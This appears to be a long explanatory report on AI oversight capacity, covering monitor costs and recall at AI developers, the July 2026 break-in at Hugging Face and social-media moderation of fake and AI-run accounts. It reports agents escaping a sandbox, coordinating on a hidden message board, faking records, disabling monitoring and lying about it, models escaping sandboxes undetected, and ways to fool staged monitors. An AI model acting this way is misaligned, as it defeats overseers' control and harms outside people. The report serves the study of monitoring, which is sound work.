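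Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic cut the overhead to about 1%. The first step actually raised the cost. Separate classifiers for questions and answers had missed attacks that looked harmless in either half, so Anthropic replaced them with one that reads both together, at 50% more compute. It then put a cheaper classifier in front, which reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and a fraction *f* of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

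*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

In Anthropic's two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The system therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for 77% of what it used.

Most of the compute now went to the lightweight check, so Anthropic replaced it with a *probe*, a simple calculation on the numbers that the main model already produces while writing its answer. A probe adds almost no compute, much like the formula that Fayyazi and colleagues applied to the inside of an agent's network. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier because the two catch partly different attacks.

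| System | Extra compute | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 23.7% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One check on both together | about 36% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages | about 7% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with probes | about 1% | 1 | 198,000 |

The two middle percentages are calculated from the relative compute use that Cunningham and colleagues report. Testers found too few weaknesses to rank the last three systems, but there is no sign that the systems using less compute were worse. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 0.38% of traffic to 0.05%. However, experts working outside the main testing programme found jailbreaks that worked across many questions against the version without probes, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

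*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of an initial low-compute check to a 2001 object-recognition system that quickly discarded the parts of an image that clearly contained nothing of interest. OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to select what its slower reasoning model should assess, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips.

Staging monitors lowers recall because the second monitor never checks what the first one lets through. Suppose a company's thorough monitor uses 20% as much compute as the agents and catches 90% of the violations it checks, while a quick check uses 0.2% as much compute as the agents.

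| Arrangement | Share passed on | Violations the quick check flags | Cost, relative to the agents | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough monitor reads everything | – | – | 20% | 90% |
| Strict quick check first | 5% | 95% | 1.2% | 85.5% |
| Looser quick check first | 20% | 99% | 4.2% | 89.1% |

The strict version saves 94% of the cost but misses 4.5 more violations per hundred. Loosening it catches most of those but makes monitoring 3.5 times as expensive. The better choice depends on how much harm each violation could do.

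An adversary can learn to look harmless to the quick check, which is usually easier to fool than the thorough monitor, or it can overload the thorough monitor by making harmless work look suspicious. If half of all work went to the thorough monitor instead of 5%, the cost would rise from 1.2% to 10.2%, and a company that had budgeted for 1.2% would have to leave most of the flagged work unread.

Anthropic's 1% figure is for classifiers that look for a few kinds of dangerous knowledge in conversations, and it does not apply to oversight in general. Sabotage by an agent can take many more forms and may spread over hours of work, so a quick check may have to flag far more for closer review, or miss far more. The percentage also depends on the size of the model being monitored. Anthropic calculated it for Claude Opus 4.0, a large model, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to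 the compute used by a smaller one.

### Spending more on building the monitor

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, wants to use much more computing power to create monitors. In *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (May 2026), it says it hopes to find a way to spend $10–100 million on extremely good monitors for coding agents. Training is mostly a one-time cost, so if the plan worked, a company could get more from each monitor without running more of them.

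The plan needs a huge number of examples with reliable labels. Some would come from tasks with a hidden side task, where a program can check whether the agent did it. For others, Apollo takes records of real coding agents and inserts misbehaviour from a library of more than 40 types. The model that labels these examples can be told what to look for, so its task is much easier than the finished monitor's.

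Apollo would then train attackers and monitors against each other, eventually with hundreds of each. Apollo hopes the monitor will improve every round, while the agents it monitors in real use won't have the same chance to adapt. They would have that chance if a developer trained them in a setting where getting past the monitor earned a reward.

In early results, combining the verdicts of several monitors helped, and so did further training. Neither having monitors debate nor letting them investigate with tools had beaten the simple combinations. Apollo has also tried having AI agents do the research, and their work ranged from "completely useless" to surprisingly good.

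Apollo Research does not report how much a monitor improves with each extra million dollars of spending. Canale's results are a reason for caution, since classifiers trained against the wrong attack stayed vulnerable however long they were trained. A monitor trained on 40 types of misbehaviour might detect all of them very well and still miss a new type. In October 2026, Apollo said it was shifting from testing companies' monitors from outside to running evaluations within the companies.

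### Slopes and thresholds

None of these experiments found a number of monitors at which failures suddenly stopped. Zaremba and colleagues come closest to reporting a threshold. In a test where a model browsed several web pages, they write that attack success approached zero once reasoning compute "exceeds a certain threshold". They don't give a value, and a gradual fall towards zero can look much the same as a threshold.

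The steepness of a curve is a better test of whether there is a threshold than how close the curve gets to zero. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of a successful attack (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow roughly as a power of the attacker's compute. Going from a 10% chance of success to 90% requires the odds to rise 81-fold. If the exponent is 1, that takes 81 times as much compute, a gentle slope. If it were 4, it would take only three times as much, and a defender would reasonably call that a threshold.

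On Panfilov and colleagues' curve, attack success rises gradually with the attacker's score by this measure. Against a target that scores 60%, an attacker would need to score 40% to succeed one time in ten and 89% to succeed nine times in ten. They assume a human tester would score about 89%.

Even when the success rate of a single attempt changes gradually with compute, a whole defence can have a sharp threshold, because several layers and many attempts can together produce one, as in Lohn's model. The experiments measure inputs to such a model, but none of them tested many attempts against a full layered defence.

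Engels and colleagues include a minimum and a maximum threshold for each player's ability in their model. Below the minimum, a player can't play the game well enough for extra ability to matter, and above the maximum, it has nothing left to learn. They saw both thresholds in a simple counting game, where the weakest AI models all did about equally badly and the strongest had all found the winning strategy. The minimum matters more for a monitor that has to understand a complicated program, because extra copies of the monitor may not make up for falling below it.

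## How much monitoring AI developers do, and what it misses

In March 2026 OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on how it monitors the coding agents its own employees use. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, a literature review by the blogger miclchen, summarises them. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning effort. It reviewed each agent's whole session, including its reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of the session's end. Less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic went unmonitored.

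Over five months, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, many because employees were deliberately testing the system. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read properly. No session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for coherent scheming. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. The two companies probably use different thresholds for flagging, so the numbers don't show whose agents behave better.

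OpenAI's monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported on their own. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and the monitor may also miss sabotage that a person would overlook. In a test where an agent tried to slip sabotage into OpenAI's code, the monitor caught every attempt, though OpenAI called the test unrealistically easy in many ways. Although its monitoring coverage was close to 100%, OpenAI said it could not confidently estimate how much the monitor misses in real traffic. AISI likewise treats the cheating its monitor detects as a lower bound.

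The 30 minutes also start at the end of the session, so if an agent leaks a file in the first minute of a six-hour session, the review may come almost six and a half hours later. OpenAI's list of future work includes checks that run before a risky action takes effect.

OpenAI has since built a larger system, which scans a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything odd to AI investigators that read the model's reasoning and tool use. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, a compute ratio of 0.2. Anthropic's conversation classifiers use only about 1%, but they look for far fewer things. OpenAI's estimate comes without a recall figure, so nobody can tell how much protection the monitoring provides.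 Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a compute ratio for monitoring its internal agents, and Google DeepMind does not appear to have published its coverage or delay either.

### What testers and later searches found

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge, and that they might have had a motive to do so. Wiblin (2026) says that METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. Rein found jobs that ran outside the monitoring and monitors that were easy to fool. Anthropic fixed one of the gaps within a day.

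Rein did not think Anthropic's monitoring had a high chance of catching any particular rogue action. But Rein expected Anthropic to catch a rogue Claude within days, or weeks at most, because it would need many actions to achieve anything much. Even a monitor that catches only 2% of rogue actions, independently of one another, has a 51% chance of catching at least one of 35 and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 150. Repetition favours the defender here because the attacker has to evade the monitor every time instead of just once. That advantage disappears if one action can do lasting damage, or if every action relies on the same trick and the monitor never detects it.

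The models were also poor at planning such an attack. Rein described 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best internal models could hardly tell which would work. These models were from early 2026, and every developer is trying to improve this kind of judgement.

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August, and they included a fourth break-in that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then ran a simple check for signs of internet access on about 481 million transcripts and had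 Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) that it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

That is reassuring about break-ins of this kind. The simple check worked because web addresses are easy to search for, whereas a subtle flaw in a program leaves no such trace.

### The budget for each action

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that AIs will take many actions that a person could understand after a lot of work, too many for developers to investigate each one thoroughly. He expects this to be a more common problem than actions no human could ever understand, which he thinks people worry about too much. A developer has to limit the effort put into checking each action to a tiny fraction of what the whole project has available. A dangerous action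 that would be obvious after a month's investigation can therefore pass a two-minute check.

Suppose a company has $1 million a month for checking ten million agent actions, or ten cents per action. If a thorough check of a code change costs $500, the company can afford 2,000 of them, or one action in 5,000, so what it catches depends on which actions it chooses to check. If it doubles the number of agents without raising the budget, it has five cents per action.

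A thorough check can be expensive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the July attack on Hugging Face, used about $400,000 of computing credits and about 1,300 transcripts, or some $300 per transcript. At that price, reading Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would cost nearly $150 billion, and reading only the 9.2 million flagged ones $2.8 billion. An ordinary transcript would cost far less, because METR's were extremely long and the money also paid for experiments. Despite the expense, the AI agents that did much of METR's reading missed some of the tampering in the transcripts, and METR said they were often unreliable.

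Shlegeris's argument implies that a monitor catches an action once the monitoring budget exceeds the amount needed to see through that action. Actions differ in subtlety, so the share a company catches should rise gradually with its budget, unless an adversary knows the budget and makes all its actions slightly too subtle for the company to catch on that budget.

He also distinguishes throughput (how many actions a company can check for its money) from latency (how long the answers take to arrive). OpenAI's coding monitor had ample throughput, but it was too slow to prevent anything that happened within a session.

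One difficulty is deciding what counts as an action. In the discussion under the essay, a reader asked what it could mean to understand a single left turn by a program solving a maze. The reply was that, for a maze, it is enough to judge where the program ends up. A change to a company's code is harder to judge because the reviewer has to know its purpose and how the surrounding code works. If an agent spreads sabotage over fifty edits, a budget that is adequate for reviewing each edit may be too small for reviewing all fifty together.

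Shlegeris accepts that no budget would be enough to check some actions. He expects these actions to matter less for the first very powerful systems, which he thinks won't be much smarter than people. If he is wrong about that, cheaper checking will help less than he hopes.

### Demand, capacity and the gap

To tell whether its budget is large enough, a company has to know how much oversight its agents need, which Chan and colleagues call *oversight demand*. Demand rises when agents do more work, make more errors or take part in higher-stakes decisions. The *oversight gap* is demand minus the oversight the company achieves, which may be less than its capacity. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research and development, including these five.

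| What the company records | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Share of deliberate test sabotage that its checks catch | Oversight capacity |
| Hours that researchers spend on oversight | Oversight achieved |
| Which actions agents may take without human approval | Oversight demand |
| Number and severity of real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Oversight demand |
| Share of AI-produced work with defects, at each level of oversight | The gap itself |

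Only the last of these measures the gap directly, and it takes the most effort, because someone has to go back and find the defects. The count of subversion attempts is easier to collect but hard to interpret. If it doubles, the agents may be behaving worse, or the company may have switched to a better monitor.

Chan and colleagues propose recording how a company divides its computing power as a sign of how far AI has taken over its research, not as a measure of oversight. If companies reported monitoring as a separate item, outsiders could calculate the ratio of compute used for monitoring to compute used for other work.

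### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI had plenty of oversight capacity but did not use it where it was needed. It was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software, without many of its usual safeguards so that it could measure its models' full capabilities. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. But there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

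On July 8 an agent found a way to leave messages for other agents in a shared service that supplied their software. METR counts about 1,200 agents that had used this message board by July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They mainly wanted clues about how OpenAI scored the test, because they believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

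The number of adversaries was not fixed in advance. More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours of its first message. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. If OpenAI had calculated a force ratio on the first evening, it would have been badly wrong three days later.

The company also had warnings, which OpenAI sets out in its technical report.

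| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes the shared service offline, which also clears the board |
| July 7 | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents build a new board and reach the internet again |
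| July 11 | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an intrusion |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents to the intrusion |

### Would more oversight have stopped it?

More copies of OpenAI's monitors would have made no difference unless OpenAI had run them on this test. The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on it. The 99.9% coverage applied to coding agents, which were not the source of the attack.

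OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the monitoring the company had by late August would have caught the agents' early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But by then OpenAI had studied the attack and improved its monitor's recall for this kind of behaviour. METR's investigation did not cover safeguards, so it does not independently check the claim.

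Computing power would probably not have been the obstacle. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were at most about 6% of them. If every agent used the same amount of computing power, devoting 20% of the total to monitoring would have given the monitors more than three times as much as the 1,200 agents used. The monitors' actual advantage would have been smaller, because the agents that drove the attack reasoned for an extraordinarily long time.

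A faster response might have worked, but the delay on June 27 came after detection. Staff had traced the alert to real agents using a real message board and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Because the June alert was not false, this rule would have called for a pause if someone had classed the alert as severe.

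A pause alone might have delayed the attack by only a few days. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, but the leaders handling the incident did not understand what the message board meant, and the agents had a new one within about a day of the restart. Speed mattered more once the attack was under way. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11 and were running commands on them that afternoon. A 30-minute limit fits between those two events, while a review the next morning would have come after both. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face likewise promises that a severe signal will now page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

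Better isolation looks like the surest of the three remedies. Without a shared service, the agents would have had no message board and no obvious route to the internet. Working separately would also have made them less capable. METR found that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents sacrificed their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. OpenAI has since removed the service from that environment. But it had tested the old sandbox before the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about, so a company still needs monitors for whatever its next sandbox fails to contain.

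OpenAI could also have reduced the amount of oversight its models needed. In a later test, the instructions and software it uses for its public products cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Giving the models safe ways to give up on an impossible task might also have helped.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring sensors. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two more cases, which OpenAI described in October. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be benign over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.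 A company therefore can't assume that its agents will leave its monitors alone, and it may have fewer working monitors just when it needs them.

### Why monitoring is getting harder

Monitors do much better when they can read an agent's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model carried out a hidden side task undetected 18% of the time, rising to 46% when its scratchpad was fully hidden.

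That advantage may not last. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Monitors have less to read when a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

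Recent models are also better at omitting a given subject from their written reasoning when told to. They still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often they omit subjects without being told to.

In another test, AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The newest model AISI tested, from a developer it did not name, managed 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, which fits Rein's view that a long chain of actions is hard to hide.

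Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases. Anthropic's audit looked only for signs inside the model that such a suspicion had shaped a choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the company will underestimate how much oversight the model needs in ordinary use. This problem should affect tests of a monitor's recall less, because in those tests the company tells the model to misbehave.

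A model's suspicion that its situation isn't real can also lead it to do harm. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that reads such reasoning has to decide whether to believe it, and may wrongly do so if the monitor is a similar model.

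AISI's overall view is less gloomy than these results might suggest. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which AISI published in May after interviewing 25 experts, identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse but concludes that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. Taylor, the lead author, rates current oversight as "Not great, not terrible" and thinks developers can usually catch a system that misbehaves deliberately.

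The Hugging Face transcripts support Taylor on this point. Agents worked hard to fake the record of their actions but made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning. METR found small fakes in about 7% of the transcripts. Some agents read the message board, called what was happening unethical and left. In OpenAI's later trials, the automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it checked.

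AISI recommends that developers keep models' reasoning in readable text and avoid training models against the signals their monitors rely on, so that models don't learn to hide those signals. The experts disagreed about whether future models will reason in text at all and, if they stopped, whether it would be enough to watch their actions and block or undo the suspicious ones.

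## Moderating AI-run accounts and AI-written content

Unlike an AI developer, a social media platform sees only what an account does on the platform, and whoever runs a banned account can open another. Platforms therefore use a series of checks, most of them automatic.

Moderation starts at sign-up, where Facebook blocks millions of attempts a day to create fake accounts, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. The accounts that get through face automatic checks, which Meta (2025) describes in a report required by the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Rate limits stop accounts from acting faster than a person plausibly would, matching tools detect copies of material that Facebook has already banned, and classifiers estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. Facebook can remove a post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer,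 and the user can then appeal.

Very few cases reach the last stage of review. In the first half of 2025, Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU, where it had about 264 million monthly users. Software closed 97% of them without human review. Facebook received about 3.8 million appeals and restored about 860,000 accounts.

AI helps both the people who run fake accounts and the platforms that try to remove them. Platforms could often detect older fake accounts because the accounts posted the same text at the same time. A language model can give each account its own wording, slang and posting schedule, and can keep up a conversation with anyone who replies. Platforms can now use classifiers that consider context, such as whether someone is using a slur or complaining about it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with cutting the prevalence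 of nudity on Facebook (the estimated share of views that go to it) from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in six months. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) lists press reports that Meta's AI could replace most of its human reviewers.

### Removals and what remains

Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that it acted on about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. The quarterly total had been 1.4 billion a year earlier and 687 million in the spring. Automatic systems found 99.9% of the 1.1 billion before any user reported them.

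That percentage covers only the accounts that Facebook caught, so it doesn't measure recall. If a platform had 10,000 fake accounts and found 999 by itself and one through a user's report, it could also claim 99.9%, even though 9,000 were still running.

In a report under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, Meta (2026) also estimated that the fake accounts remaining on Facebook made up about 4% of daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Facebook removed 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth, yet it apparently ended up with more of them, most likely because attackers opened more. Meta expects the number of removals to vary with attackers' behaviour.

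The two figures give a rough idea of how long a fake account lasts. If Facebook has two billion daily users, 5% is 100 million accounts, and at 12 million removals a day the average fake account would survive for about eight days. Lifespans vary widely, since Facebook catches many accounts within minutes of their creation, while a carefully run one may last for months.

Platforms employ few moderators relative to their users. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for 189 million EU users in its August 2026 report, or about 20 per million, according to Social Media Today (2026). Meta had about 5,900 moderators shared between Facebook and Instagram, or 11 to 20 per million people, depending on how many use both.

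Total removals divided by the number of moderators is a poor measure of moderators' work, because software can remove most items without human review. TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, and software removed 94.1% of them without human review. The rest come to about 1,600 per moderator over the six months, compared with nearly 28,000 when all removals are counted.

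The totals also depend on what a platform counts. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. The total for the second half was 112 million, but it was the first to include comments, as Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026) notes. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci's *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that TikTok's DSA report listed 259 million actions taken on the platform's own initiative in that second half, while the EU's public database, which should match the report, listed 169 million.

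Even a perfect count of removals would not measure oversight capacity. Suppose two platforms each have 100 moderators and remove a million violations a month, but the first has 1.1 million violations in total and the second has ten million. The first catches 91% of them and the second 10%. The second platform's removals per moderator would double if it caught 20% of violations, but also if it still caught 10% and the number of violations doubled.

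### How much the classifiers miss

Since the second half of 2025, the EU has required large platforms to report recall and precision (the share of flagged items that break a rule). Trujillo and colleagues collected these figures, among others.

| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 86% | 0.15% |
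| YouTube, advertisements | 96% | 99.96% |

YouTube surely doesn't miss 99.85% of violations, so it probably calculates recall differently from the others. YouTube also reports 98.9% accuracy on users' content, but its figures imply that about 1% of that content violates its rules, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be just as accurate. Each company defines and labels its own violations, so the table can't show whether X really catches nearly twice the share that Facebook does.

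To estimate recall, a platform needs a sample of posts that people have labelled correctly. If an AI-run account is good enough to pass for a person, the labellers will miss it too, and the platform's measured recall won't fall. Prevalence estimates also depend on how accurately people label posts. Nudity on Instagram seemed to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work.

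Error rates vary just as widely with the denominator. Meta puts precision at about 91% on Facebook in mid-2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven was a mistake. It also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in late 2025. Both can be true because people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of that would be hundreds of millions.

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed over two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all decisions is probably much lower than 30%. Facebook restored accounts in 23% of appeals against closure, but the restored accounts were only 0.8% of those it closed.

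If the number of reviewers were the limiting factor, languages with more reviewers might have fewer moderation mistakes. Meta's report for the first half of 2025 gives, for each EU language, the number of reviewers and the share of automatic decisions on posts that Facebook later reversed.

| Language | Reviewers per million Facebook users | Automatic decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 24 | 6.8% |
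| German | 17 | 18.5% |
| Romanian | 7 | 6.0% |
| Danish | 5 | 16.2% |

Across the 16 languages that are easiest to match to countries, the correlation between the two columns is practically zero. This is only weak evidence that reviewers don't matter, because extra reviewers may also find and reverse more mistakes. But it doesn't support a rule such as "ten moderators per million users".

### Swarms

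*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a more capable opponent than the ordinary fake account. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human supervision and can operate across several platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas, test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work.

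They contrast this with Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran by hand. In that campaign, 1% of users accounted for about 70% of the exposure, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. A swarm could reach more communities and join their conversations for months.

Autonomous AI influence operations are still mostly a forecast. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder and Badji, 2026) reported no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running such operations at scale. The known operations use AI under human direction. A Pakistani network that Meta took down used it to choose targets, write in several languages and make realistic videos. Meta's threat report for the first half of 2026 covers six covert networks with about 1,450 Facebook accounts in total, a tiny number compared with a billion fake accounts a quarter. Finding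 those accounts took an investigation, but a count of removals treats each one the same as a spam account.

Schroeder and colleagues propose several defences, and are frank about their limits:

- Platforms would continuously look for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, and outsiders would audit the results. Attackers could train their agents to resemble a real grassroots movement.
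- Users could turn on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. A swarm could corrupt the shield with false reports.
- Accounts could prove that a person stands behind them, ideally without revealing who. Many people have no identity documents, and attackers can hijack verified accounts.
- Regulators could go after the market for fake engagement, and an international observatory could publish verified reports of incidents.

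Looking for coordination gives moderators more chances to catch a swarm than judging accounts singly, and the number of chances grows with the swarm's size. A thousand accounts form about half a million pairs, any of which may reveal a connection. This advantage shrinks if the accounts have little in common besides their goal.

Schroeder and colleagues also argue that well-meaning swarms couldn't simply outnumber malicious ones, because outrage spreads more easily than civil messages and honest defenders can't use deception. They would allow clearly labelled defensive agents only against verified manipulation and under strict public control. Beyond some point, adding more of these agents to a platform could drown out the people they were supposed to protect.

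### Buying fake accounts to see who notices

No platform appears to have published a detection rate for coordinated AI accounts. Researchers have tried to measure one in simulations, where they know which accounts are fake. *TeleTwin* (2026), which builds a simulated version of Telegram for this purpose, cites an earlier experiment in which detectors trained on older bots lost accuracy against a simulated botnet run by language models. Tools that recognise machine-written text are of limited help because they assess messages one at a time and are unreliable on short posts in several languages.

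The best outside test of live platforms relies on purchased fake engagement, which may or may not involve AI. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, buys fake likes, comments and followers and checks which ones stay online. Because the centre knows what it bought, it can estimate recall without relying on a platform's labels. In the 2019 round, it paid €300, and four-fifths of the purchased engagement was still online four weeks later.

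The latest round, NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), covered seven platforms in autumn 2025. More than 30,000 accounts delivered over 100,000 pieces of fake engagement for about €252, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. VKontakte, a Russian network, removed 96% of the accounts the centre identified, but on most of the platforms the majority were still active after four weeks. These accounts had already survived long enough for someone to sell their services, so platforms probably catch a higher share of all fake accounts.

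The price may also explain why Schroeder and colleagues mention small subscription fees. A fee of €1 per account would have cost the owners of the 30,000 accounts €30,000, about 120 times what the centre paid. A seller could spread that cost over many customers, but only if the accounts lasted, so fees and faster removal would each make the other more effective.

### A network of agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. It reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by February 2, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) later counted over two million registered agents.

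Less was happening on Moltbook than the numbers suggested. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that the interaction resembled human exchange only superficially, without sustained conversation. A study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that a tenth of the posts received 96.64% of the upvotes. It was also unclear who was posting. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz, which found millions of exposed access keys and called Moltbook a network "any human can control".

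Large groups of agents can still do harm. Moltbook's agents had no common goal, unlike the OpenAI agents that cooperated to attack Hugging Face. A shared goal seems to matter much more than the number of accounts, so a force ratio based on accounts is even less informative.

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found tightly knit clusters in which the best-connected agents dealt mainly with poorly connected ones, a combination that is unusual in human networks. Platforms could look for this pattern as a possible sign of AI-run accounts, although a swarm built to blend in with human users might not produce it.

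### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia was using software against vandalism long before platforms faced language models. The best-known program, ClueBot NG, has run on the English edition since 2010 and undoes bad edits within seconds. Its operators set it to revert at most 0.1% of good edits by mistake, and estimate that it catches about 40% of vandalism at that setting. With an earlier limit of 0.25%, it caught about 55%.

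Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism. The stricter setting catches 2,000 of them and wrongly reverts 95 good edits, or one for every 21 catches. The looser setting catches 750 more but wrongly reverts about 140 more good edits, or one for every five additional catches. Wikipedia can use the stricter setting because volunteers check what the bot leaves.

ClueBot NG also broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time, which created an unusually clean natural experiment. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) found that bad edits stayed up almost twice as long during the outages, but that people and other tools eventually reverted them. The outages were short, however, and volunteers who can work harder for a week to make up for the loss of a major layer of defence may not be able to do so for a year.

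AI-written articles take more work to check than crude vandalism because somebody has to verify claims that look plausible. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia banned using language models to write article content, except for copyediting and translation. When text shows clear signs of AI writing, an editor can now remove it without checking every sentence.

### Has any platform crossed a threshold?

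Evidence of a capacity threshold would be a sharp rise in abuse after a modest cut in enforcement. None of the recent cuts on large platforms clearly caused such a rise, though most of them are poor tests of whether a threshold exists.

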